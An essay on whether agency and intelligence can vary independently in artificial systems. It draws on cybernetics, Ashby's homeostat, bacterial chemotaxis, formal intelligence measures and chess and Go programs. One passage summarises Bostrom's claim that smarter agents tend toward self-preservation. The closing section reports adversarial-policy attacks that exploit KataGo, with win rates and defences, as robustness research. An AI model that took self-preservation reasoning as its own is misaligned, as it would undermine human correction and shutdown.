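# Is Agency Independent of Intelligence in Artificial Systems?

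## What do agency and intelligence mean here, and what would it be for them to be independent?

A thermostat keeps a room close to a chosen temperature. When someone opens a window and the room cools, it turns on the heating without forecasting the weather. A chess program can trace the consequences of a move many turns ahead, but it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging its computer. These examples suggest that agency, in the sense of resisting interference, is a different property from intelligence, in the sense of foresight. Writers in cybernetics, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the two are independent, and in what sense, partly because the evidence is incomplete and partly because they attach different meanings to both words.

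Agency here means a system's capacity to maintain itself or an outcome despite disturbances. A disturbance is a change inside or outside the system that would push it or the outcome off course if nothing responded. Intelligence is the ability to predict what will happen and to choose actions by working out their consequences. A system has more agency if it can handle more kinds of disturbance or larger ones, and more intelligence if it predicts further ahead, more accurately or in a wider range of situations.

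The thermostat belongs to a family of devices that W. Ross Ashby described in his 1956 textbook of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. One of his examples, reprinted in *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 5* (2019), is a heated water-bath whose temperature should stay between 36 and 37°C. A cold draught, added cold water or a cold object dropped in could drive the temperature out of that range, and the regulating machinery acts to lessen the effect of such disturbances. Holding a variable near a target in this way is regulation, and Ashby does not mention prediction in his account of the water-bath. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that a thermostat has agency in the stronger sense, because it holds that agency begins only when a system organizes its action around an aim.

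### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between holding a course and predicting is older than AI as a field. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by an object's observable inputs and outputs, and left its internal structure aside. Their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

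The classification divides behaviour in stages. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands move in an orderly way toward no final condition. Purposeful behaviour is then divided by whether it uses feedback, which here means that the remaining distance from the goal guides what the object does next. A frog snapping at a fly moves too fast for any such correction. Prediction enters only after these divisions. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes a higher order of prediction,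 since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

The essay has a category for systems that correct their course without predicting, but none for systems that predict without correcting anything, because it treats prediction only as a subdivision of purposeful behaviour with feedback. I doubt this amounts to an early argument that prediction depends on purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues were sorting visible behaviour, and a machine that only issued forecasts would show little of it. They also conceded that each of their divisions singles out one feature arbitrarily. Their labels apply to particular behaviours rather than whole animals. For example, they count a bloodhound following a scent trail as non-predictive because, in their view, smell indicates only how near the source is.

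In 2013 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, asked whether there are intelligent non-agents or non-intelligent agents. The commenter also asked whether, if the two properties are correlated but not identical, someone could "orthogonalize" them, that is, measure each on its own axis. One reply proposed the pocket calculator as an intelligent non-agent. The participants had no shared definition of agency, and there are still many candidates. A wiki page, *Comparison of terms related to agency*, lists more than a dozen things to check for, including an explicit model of the world and the ability to keep working when the environment changes. Its test cases include a thermostat and a chess algorithm that only searches a tree of moves.

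### What persists, and why a rock does not count

The definition of agency covers two kinds of persistence, self-maintenance and goal persistence. A system maintains itself when it keeps its own parts and operation going, as a living cell does when it repairs its membrane. It has goal persistence when it keeps restoring or pursuing the same result despite obstacles. The target-seeking torpedo has goal persistence without self-maintenance, because it corrects its course whenever the ship turns but destroys itself when it achieves its goal. The thermostat likewise keeps restoring the room's temperature but does nothing to repair its own corroding contacts.

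Pursuing goals and preserving oneself are harder to tell apart in organisms, because so much of what an organism pursues is its own continuation. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases its account of goals on organisms. It argues that goals arise with a self-maintaining network whose continued existence determines what counts as success or failure, and that a target a designer assigns to a machine is a poor model for them. The distinction matters more for artificial systems. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that software agents could switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so preserving one particular copy need not matter to them, even where the continuity of their goals does.

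A system can maintain an outcome despite disturbances without resisting a change to which outcome it pursues. The thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees despite draughts, but if someone turns the dial to 18, it will hold 18 just as steadily. A claim that a machine "keeps its goal" is therefore incomplete until it is clear which kind of change the machine has withstood.

Survival alone is a poor measure of agency because it would make agency something like hardness. *Cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which Ashby defines survival exactly. He lists the states a mouse may be in, marks some of them as the states of a living mouse, and treats an encounter with a cat as an operation that turns one state into another. The mouse has survived if the resulting state is still among the marked ones. A granite boulder also meets this definition, since it remains among the states we call "boulder" through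 centuries of rain. By this standard, it would outrank every thermostat and most animals.

The boulder's stability is passive because the boulder does nothing in response to the rain. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make a similar distinction between a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, and a grain of sand tossed about by the same current. They add that the distinction holds even when the two move in similar patterns.

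In the extract published as *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 9* (2019), Ashby himself treats a tortoise's shell, which passively blocks bites and blows, as fundamentally the same as defence by skilled counter-action, because both stop disturbances from reaching what matters. This grouping makes sense for a theory of regulation. Applied to agency, however, it would make it trivial to show that agency doesn't need intelligence, since a shell obviously needs none. Requiring a response rules out that trivial answer.

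A marble in a bowl is a borderline case, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as a process that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite perturbations. This definition captures goal persistence well in general, but the marble appears to meet it. The energy test of 1943 helps exclude the marble, because the push and gravity supply all the energy for its return, whereas a heating system burns its own fuel. But the test also excludes a thermostat without its boiler, which only controls energy that remains outside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted that as passive, like the soaring of a bird. The thermostat passes only if the boiler belongs to the system. This is a first instance of a wider difficulty about the frame, meaning the choice of what counts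 as the system, its inputs, its actions and its goal.

### Why a standard measure of intelligence will not do

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) distills definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper then expresses this definition mathematically. The result is the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence, but it does not measure intelligence in the narrow sense of prediction and planning.

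In their set-up an agent, written π, and an environment, written μ, take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number that tells the agent how good its current situation is. The agent answers with an action, which may depend on the whole history so far. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1, and the expected total that agent π collects in environment μ is written $V_\mu^\pi$. The measure adds up these totals over the set E of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that respect the limit on reward:

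$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The term K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so ten more bits reduce it to about a thousandth. An agent's intelligence is therefore the reward it can expect over all computable environments, with simple environments weighted most heavily. Nobody can calculate this measure exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offered it as a definition, which a practical test could only approximate.

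Foresight does raise an agent's score on the measure. For example, an agent resting at the bottom of a playground slide receives a small reward in every round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the following round earns sixteen times what resting would earn in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. Breadth also raises the score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-championship level, scores very low because it can do nothing in any environment except chess. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards ranks above it.

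But the quantity inside the sum is reward, or success. Suppose an environment gives reward for every minute a temperature stays in range and keeps disturbing the temperature. A device that merely regulates could score as well there as one that forecasts each disturbance, and its score would measure goal persistence. Conversely, a system that predicted everything perfectly but never let its predictions influence its actions would score no higher than one that took the same actions blindly, because only actions affect reward. Legg and Hutter recognized and accepted this. They allowed that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but thought such intelligence unobservable and of no practical consequence. They faulted an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, which only involves continuing or completing sequences, for being static and limited to passive environments.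 They made the same complaint about W. D. Smith's definition, which scores an agent's answers to a series of set problems, and added that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

That may be right for their purpose. But the insightful spectator is the case at issue here, and a measure that gives it a low score by definition can't be used to test whether prediction and effective action can occur separately. The measure also doesn't capture self-maintenance. The agent in the formula is a mathematical function that always delivers its next action, so no event in any environment can damage it. The nearest equivalent of death is an environment that stops giving reward.

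*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also interprets the measure as one of decision-making performance. It approves of this but rejects the appeal to simplicity used to justify the weights. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which discusses agents built from large language models (LLMs), argues that the usual benchmarks for AI agents also conflate intelligence with agency.

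### Four senses of independence

Two properties are independent by definition when neither concept mentions the other. The definitions given above meet this condition, because we can describe how the thermostat responds to draughts without mentioning prediction, and what the chess program calculates without mentioning disturbance. Other definitions do not. Hafez and Nazeri (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, define agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and say that intelligence also requires learning from interaction and monitoring how well that learning works. Under these definitions, agency without prediction and intelligence without agency are both contradictions. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but lack intelligence, which is close to the reverse of what the chess program suggests. Whether two properties are independent by definition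 depends on how a writer defines them, and properties that are independent in this sense may still usually occur together. For example, the definition of a heart does not mention kidneys, but animals with hearts generally have kidneys.

Agency and intelligence are independent in possibility if every combination of the two, at every level, could occur in some system. One working example is enough to prove that a combination is possible, so the thermostat shows that a narrow kind of agency can exist without prediction. But examples at the extremes do not prove that every combination is possible, because a system might still have to predict disturbances to cope with a very wide range of them.

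Whether agency and intelligence vary together across existing systems is a statistical question. A researcher could rate a thousand AI agents on both and see whether the better predictors are also harder to knock off course. The result would depend heavily on the sample. A survey that mixed boulders with mammals would show a strong correlation simply because boulders lack both. Chai and Railton argue that in nature intelligence could emerge only together with the agency needed to sustain it, which suggests a correlation among animals. They expect a close link in machines too, because acting is a way of learning. But engineers can build a machine for one task and leave out everything else, which natural selection could seldom do.

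Agency and intelligence are causally independent if changing one does not change the other. If an engineer doubles the chess program's search depth, the program plays better but still does nothing about being unplugged. For that program and that disturbance, more intelligence does not produce more agency. One property might also affect the other without being affected by it. A correlation between them does not show that either affects the other, because longer training might raise both in a language model.

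Taken at face value, the examples so far fill all four corners of the possibility claim:

| | Low intelligence | High intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Low agency | A rock | A chess program when someone reaches for the plug |
| High agency | A thermostat, for room temperature; an amoeba, for its own survival | A human being |

A rating of "high" is generous for the thermostat, which handles one variable and a few kinds of disturbance. The chess program, by contrast, could be underrated. During a game it responds to every obstacle its opponent creates and keeps trying to win, which looks like a high degree of goal persistence. It belongs in the top row only if we consider the room and the power supply as well as the board.

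### How this differs from the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis sounds similar to the claim that agency and intelligence are independent, but it is about goals rather than agency. It holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. For example, a superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to its meaning here. But his thesis concerns what an agent aims at, rather than how well it keeps pursuing that aim under interference. Two identical thermostats set to 18 and 22 degrees have different goals but the same agency. The thesis also covers only agents that already have some goal, so it doesn't address whether an intelligent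 system must be an agent at all.

The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice. Readers can miss this because the word "orthogonal" suggests statistics. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* introduces it as "varying independently of each other, to some extent", which could equally describe a correlation. Bostrom also allows for exceptions. Very complex motivations may need more memory than a very unintelligent system has, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

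A person can fully accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence puts little constraint on what a system wants, and still believe that intelligence leads to agency. Bostrom comes close to this position. His paper also defends the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Self-preservation is one of these, since an agent can usually do more to achieve its future goals if it still exists. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize such reasons, which would make it more likely to try to preserve itself.

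## Can a system hold out against disturbance without predicting or planning?

A thermostat can, within limits, and a little arithmetic shows how well it does. Suppose that a room loses K watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. A controller measures the room's temperature T and makes the heater supply G watts for every degree by which the room falls short of its target. (Many household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but the principle is the same.) The room settles at the temperature where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

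$$G\,(T_{\text{target}} - T) = K\,(T - T_{\text{outside}})$$

Let the target be 20°C, K be 100 and G be 900. When it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 19°C, where it loses 900 watts and, being one degree short of the target, receives 900 watts. If the air outside then cools to 0°C, the room settles at 18°C, where loss and supply are both 1,800 watts. A room whose heater stayed at 900 watts would have dropped to 9°C. In general, when it turns D degrees colder outside, the uncontrolled room settles D degrees lower, and the controlled room settles lower by only

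$$\frac{D}{1 + G/K}$$

which is one degree when D is 10 and G/K is 9.

This device does not forecast anything. The heater's output depends only on the room's current temperature, and the controller has no outdoor thermometer, so it responds to quite different disturbances in the same way. If the outdoor temperature stayed at 10°C but someone opened a window and doubled K, both rooms would cool from 19°C, the controlled one to about 18.2°C and the uncontrolled one to 14.5°C.

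Because the heater responds only to an existing shortfall, some shortfall remains for as long as the cold lasts. A larger G reduces the shortfall, but if the radiators are slow to warm up, too large a G makes the temperature overshoot and swing. Integral control, which also adds up past shortfalls, can eliminate the shortfall, though some theorists regard it as a hidden model of the disturbance. The heater's capacity sets a harder limit. If it can supply at most 1,800 watts, each degree the outside temperature drops below freezing lowers the room temperature by a full degree, just as it would without a controller.

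A thermostat makes no predictions while it runs, although its designer had to predict how its parts would affect one another. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, lists six effects that the designer of a gas thermostat has to consider, from whether a rise in temperature expands the capsule that senses it to how a bigger flame affects the capsule. If one part is fitted the wrong way round, the device may drive the temperature away from its target. Ashby also built a machine that finds the right connections by trial, so regulation does not always require someone to work them out beforehand.

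### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how an animal comes to behave well in situations its reflexes have not prepared it for. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may stalk it or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance and moves as the fire grows or dies down.

Ashby's explanation starts from essential variables, his term for the quantities on which an animal's survival depends. They are so closely linked that a large change in one soon upsets the others. A fall in a man's systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury will quickly kill him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one makes no difference to his survival. Ashby counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps each essential variable within its limits.

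The machine, which he named the homeostat, has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre, and this current pushes on the magnets of the other three. For each of these connections, one control sets the direction of the push and another sets its strength. With some settings, all four magnets return to the centre after someone displaces one, but with others they swing outwards faster and faster.

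A second mechanism changes the settings. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a stepping switch replaces that unit's settings with the next ones on a list. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet returns within the limit. Ashby filled the lists from a published table of random numbers, so nobody had chosen the values for their effects. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes this as a double feedback loop. The inner loop corrects deviations, and when the inner loop's corrections fail, the outer loop replaces it.

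In one experiment Ashby used a single unit and reversed its connection by hand, so that it pushed the magnet further out instead of correcting it. The magnet crossed the limit, and the first new setting brought it back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. He then tried complications he hadn't thought of when he built the machine, such as joining two magnets with a glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable and stepped through its settings until it reached some that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again.

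The homeostat does not predict what a setting will do before trying it, or keep a record of the settings that failed. This makes it a difficult case for definitions of agency that require a model. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say that a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They exclude the thermostat because it cannot adapt in this way. But when Ashby reversed the connection, he changed the effect of the homeostat's own output, and the machine recovered without representing the old effect or the new one. The homeostat would still fail their definition because it has no outcome model, but it shows that a system can adapt to changed consequences without one.

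Adapting by random search can be slow. If each of ten connections is as likely to be wrong as right, and all ten have to be right together, only one combination in 1,024 will work, and the search will need about a thousand attempts on average. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat in control of a simulated robot and found that adding units made adaptation take longer. Ashby judged the principle inadequate for systems in which every variable is active all the time, and later studied systems whose parts can rest while others change.

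Searching by trial and error can also be dangerous, because the system detects a bad setting only after it has begun to do harm. Ashby imagined an autopilot with its connections to the ailerons reversed. An ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse until the plane was lost. A homeostat in its place would start changing its settings once the roll grew large enough, and would level the plane when it reached a good one. This works only if the plane survives the search. For living things, Ashby required the changes to begin before any essential variable reached a lethal value. A system that could predict the effect of a setting could reject a bad one without trying it.

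### Single-celled organisms

Ashby's first living example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that attaches itself to a surface and lives in a tube. He quotes the zoologist H. S. Jennings, who released a cloud of carmine particles into the water that *Stentor* draws toward its mouth. At first the animal carried on as normal. Then it bent to one side, and when that failed, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia to throw the particles off. Next it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. If the carmine was still there when it emerged, it contracted again at once. After ten or fifteen minutes, it broke loose and swam away to form a new tube elsewhere.

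Like the homeostat, *Stentor* keeps changing what it does until the disturbance stops. But *Stentor* usually tried its responses in the same order, and the later ones were more disruptive because a contracted animal can't feed. Natural selection seems to have shaped this order, making it less random than Ashby's lists. Ashby also had to assume that *Stentor* contains something equivalent to his stepping switches. Jennings's observations are consistent with a search by trial, but they don't reveal the mechanism.

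Bacterial chemotaxis, which is movement up or down a chemical gradient, is a clearer case. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that turn it in a new direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is higher than it was a few seconds earlier. This makes runs toward the source last longer than runs away from it, so the bacterium gradually drifts toward food.

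Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009) that an observer sees the bacterium moving through a gradient, but the bacterium senses only one intensity that rises and falls. It has no access to its own movements through space, so it cannot have a map of where the food is.

One could call this a minimal form of prediction, because tumbling less helps only if a rising concentration is likely to keep rising. But the bacterium doesn't compare the results of tumbling and swimming on before it acts. Natural selection has built a regularity of the environment into its response, much as a thermostat's designer builds in the fact that a flame warms a room. If intelligence means working out consequences, the bacterium has almost none. Unlike the thermostat, it depends on the outcome it pursues, because the food keeps it alive.

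### Is a ball in a bowl doing the same thing?

These systems all return to some condition after a disturbance, and so do some much simpler things. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* offers a general account of them through the idea of an optimizing system. Such a system reaches a small set of targets from a range of starting points, called its basin of attraction, despite perturbations. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Likewise, if someone removes some walls of a half-built house at night, the builders put them back the next day.

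A satellite does not qualify, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit instead of returning to the old one. A rock does not qualify either, because the set of states it tends toward (its target set) is no smaller than the set it can start from (its basin). It stays a rock until something breaks it, and then has no tendency to become one again. The definition itself therefore excludes this kind of passive stability.

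Flint, however, explicitly counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone will stop there, but a capable robot will lift it over. The robot makes the system robust to more kinds of perturbation but also adds new weaknesses, since one altered bit in its memory could disable it or reverse its goal. For Flint, the ball and the robot differ in degree. *Defining optimization* notes that most attempts at a definition also count such simple cases, and that people are interested in optimization because it is somehow unusual, surprising or impressive. That may explain why the ball seems a poor example, but it isn't a principled reason to exclude it, because an observer's reaction is not a fact about how the ball behaves.

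Behaviour alone may not be enough to distinguish a system that measures its state and acts on the result from one that doesn't. If a huge tank of water at 20°C behind one wall replaced the room's heater, and 900 watts passed through the wall for every degree of difference between the tank and the room, the equation for the room would stay the same. So would the one-degree drop when it turns ten degrees colder outside. Yet no part of this arrangement would measure the temperature and act on the result. Heat would flow from the tank into the room because the room is colder, just as the ball rolls downhill. The source of the energy doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because the tank supplies heat as much as a boiler does.

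The difference appears when someone interferes with the mechanism. If the thermometer sticks at 19°C, the heater still works but the correction stops. The tank has no equivalent part that could fail while heat kept flowing. A small turn of the dial also makes the controlled room settle at a new temperature, whereas changing the temperature the tank settles at means heating or cooling all the water. Flint calls this second property retargetability, and he observes that there is generally no microscopic change that would send a ball to a different place in its valley.

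Retargetability can't be a requirement for agency, though. A tree grows a new trunk after being cut down, but changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. The stuck-thermometer test is a better guide because it checks whether the correction depends on a signal about the disturbed variable. Excluding the ball is still partly a choice about what to call a response, but the thermostat passes both tests, so the case for regulation without prediction doesn't depend on that choice.

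### The thermostat does not maintain itself

A more serious objection is that although the thermostat regulates, this does not make it an agent, because it maintains the room and not itself. If the room freezes, the harm falls on the people inside rather than on the thermostat.

The objection draws on a biological tradition associated with Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components it depends on and, in doing so, separates itself from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that the reactions need. If either fails, the other soon does too. By contrast, a thermostat's parts do not produce one another, and they could sit unused for years with little change.

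Barandiaran and colleagues built on this tradition to propose three conditions for agency. Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its environment through its own interdependent processes, so that its boundary is more than an observer's convenience. Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and the environment. Normativity means that its activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organization, such as what it needs in order to continue. They test the conditions on five cases:

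| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium performing chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium counts as an agent in the interaction described. The kitten's temperature stays within its limits, as Ashby would require, but its mother keeps it there.

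Asymmetry proved the hardest condition to state. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining it by who supplies the energy, which resembles the test that led Rosenblueth and colleagues to call a soaring bird passive. But a gliding bird can steer toward a target with slight movements of its wings while the wind supplies most of the energy. They concluded that what matters is whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

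$$\Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here S is the state of the system, p stands for the conditions the system can alter, and H describes how its state alters them during an interval T. For example, a diver on a cliff cannot change gravity, but with a few muscle movements she can go from standing on rock to falling freely.

Under the full definition, a system is an agent if it is a network of processes, each of which depends on another and enables another, and if it changes its exchanges with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. The thermostat changes the room's heat supply according to its own state, so it nearly meets the asymmetry condition. It fails the other two conditions because its parts do not sustain one another and a person sets its target. However, the definition does not require a system to be alive. The processes could also be patterns of neural activity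 or social habits, so the definition allows for artificial agents.

The definition doesn't mention prediction, planning or a model of the world either, and the bacterium meets it. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) presents an even simpler case, a model that couples a minimal metabolism to a mechanism for climbing a chemical gradient. Someone who accepts the objection must therefore give up the thermostat as an example of agency without intelligence, but can use the bacterium instead.

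### Does agency itself involve anticipation?

*A Matter of Time* argues that returning to a preferred state is too easy a test of agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurrent ways. If an observer may ascribe agency to anything with a preferred state, the word no longer distinguishes norms that a system generates from functions that a user has assigned to it, and biologists need it to make that distinction.

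This is a good reason not to treat every optimizing system as an agent, and Flint doesn't. He classes the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. The argument also applies to the broad definition of agency as keeping oneself or an outcome going, which counts the thermostat as an agent. That definition still excludes rocks and satellites, but calling a system an agent under it doesn't tell us whether the system maintains itself or something that other people want. The argument is less fair to Barandiaran and colleagues. *A Matter of Time* groups them with Ashby and says such approaches lose internally generated norms, but their third condition requires those norms.

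*A Matter of Time* itself proposes tying agency more closely to prediction. It holds that a self-maintaining system becomes an agent only when it adjusts its exchanges with the environment in light of possible futures. This anticipation doesn't require a separate predictor, so the proposal may still allow agency without intelligence. Processes inside the system run at different speeds, and present measurements together with traces of the past influence what it does next. A bacterium that compares the present concentration of a chemical with an earlier one might well qualify as an agent.

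If it does, this kind of anticipation is much simpler than working out the consequences of actions, and an agent can have it with almost no intelligence. If anticipation in the paper is closer to forecasting, then the bacterium is not an agent, but only because the definition requires agents to forecast. The definition also requires an agent's norms to come from its own organization, and that requirement doesn't depend on the one about forecasting.

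The thermostat has goal persistence, and the bacterium also maintains itself, so both kinds of persistence can occur without planning or explicit prediction. How far this extends is less certain. Ashby thought that feedback could produce goal-seeking of unlimited complexity in machines without any "intelligent" factor. His example was an automatic anti-aircraft gun whose radar tracks both the target and the bursts of its own shells, so that each miss corrects the next shot. He claimed that such a gun would follow a plane through all its manoeuvres. But a shell takes time to arrive, and a gun that corrects only for past misses may keep missing a pilot who changes course after every shot.

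## Can a system predict and plan well without keeping itself or its goal going?

Chess programs are the usual example of a system that predicts and plans well without keeping itself or its goal going, and how they choose moves shows why. A chess program has a model of the rules that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The program searches by applying this model repeatedly, first to its own possible moves, then to the opponent's replies, and so on. There are far too many continuations to follow to the end of the game, so it stops early and evaluates the positions it has reached.

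Suppose a program compares two moves by looking one reply ahead. After move A, the opponent's replies can lead to positions worth +5 or −3 to the program. After move B, they can lead to +1 or +2. The program scores each move as if the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so A scores −3, B scores +1, and it plays B. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less computation by abandoning a move as soon as it finds a reply bad enough to rule that move out. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), all the strong chess programs before AlphaZero combined this kind of search with knowledge specific to the game.

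AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, uses a neural network that learned entirely by playing against itself. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability of being the right choice and estimates the chance of winning. The search starts from the current position and walks down a growing tree of continuations. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

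$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q is the average result so far of walks that included the move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The sum runs over all the moves available at s. The first term is larger for moves that have led to good results, and the second is larger for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

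For example, suppose c is 1 and a position has only two legal moves. The search has tried the first move 99 times, with an average result of 0.60, and the second once, with a result of 0.40. If the network gave the second move a probability of 0.10, that move scores 0.90 against 0.69 for the first, and the search tries it next. If the network gave it only 0.01, it scores 0.45 against about 0.70, and the search tries the first move again. The network's probabilities therefore determine much of what the search examines. After a set number of walks, known as visits, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

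*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program.

### What the search leaves out

AlphaZero's search tree contains only board positions, legal moves, and numbers concerning the chance of winning. It doesn't include the power cable or the operator. If the same game were in progress in two rooms, and someone in one of them were reaching for the plug, the program would receive the same input in both. Nothing about the plug could therefore affect its move, however deeply it searched.

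AlphaZero's search represents the program's own future only as a series of moves. The search may include moves AlphaZero would play thirty turns from now, but it has no branch in which the program is switched off before then.

The program also does not protect its goal. If an engineer reversed the sign of the evaluations, the program would search just as far ahead for ways to lose. AlphaZero does not modify its own objectives, as *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) observes, but its goal stays the same only because nothing has interfered with it.

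One could object that the plug example shows a limit of AlphaZero's intelligence as much as a lack of agency. The program has no information about the room, so it can't predict what will happen there. On this view, the example compares intelligence in one domain with agency in another. A fairer test would disturb the program through the board, where it predicts well, and researchers have done this in Go.

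### Weak opponents that beat a strong Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that works much like AlphaZero, plays far better than the best humans under ordinary conditions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) examines whether this strength protects KataGo from an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

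They trained such an opponent, called an adversary, by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the numbers inside the network. Its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started winning.

The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) had found individual positions where such programs make mistakes that amateurs can recognize. It objected that a later attempt to beat KataGo did not succeed under realistic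 judging. The objection is partly justified for the passing trick, because human players would have scored those final positions differently.

Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. This adversary places a small group of stones in KataGo's territory, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 of its test games against KataGo without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

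The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the paper's authors, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

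In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied defences more systematically. They tested KataGo after more training on ring positions, and also put it through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. In KataGo's usual convolutional network, information passes mainly between neighbouring points. They trained new adversaries against each defence, with the results below. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organization FAR.AI.

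| Defended program | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | A different ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| The same | A "gift" of two stones that KataGo makes for no good reason | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further ring training | A larger, oblong ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a very small group inside | 42% at 65,536 visits |
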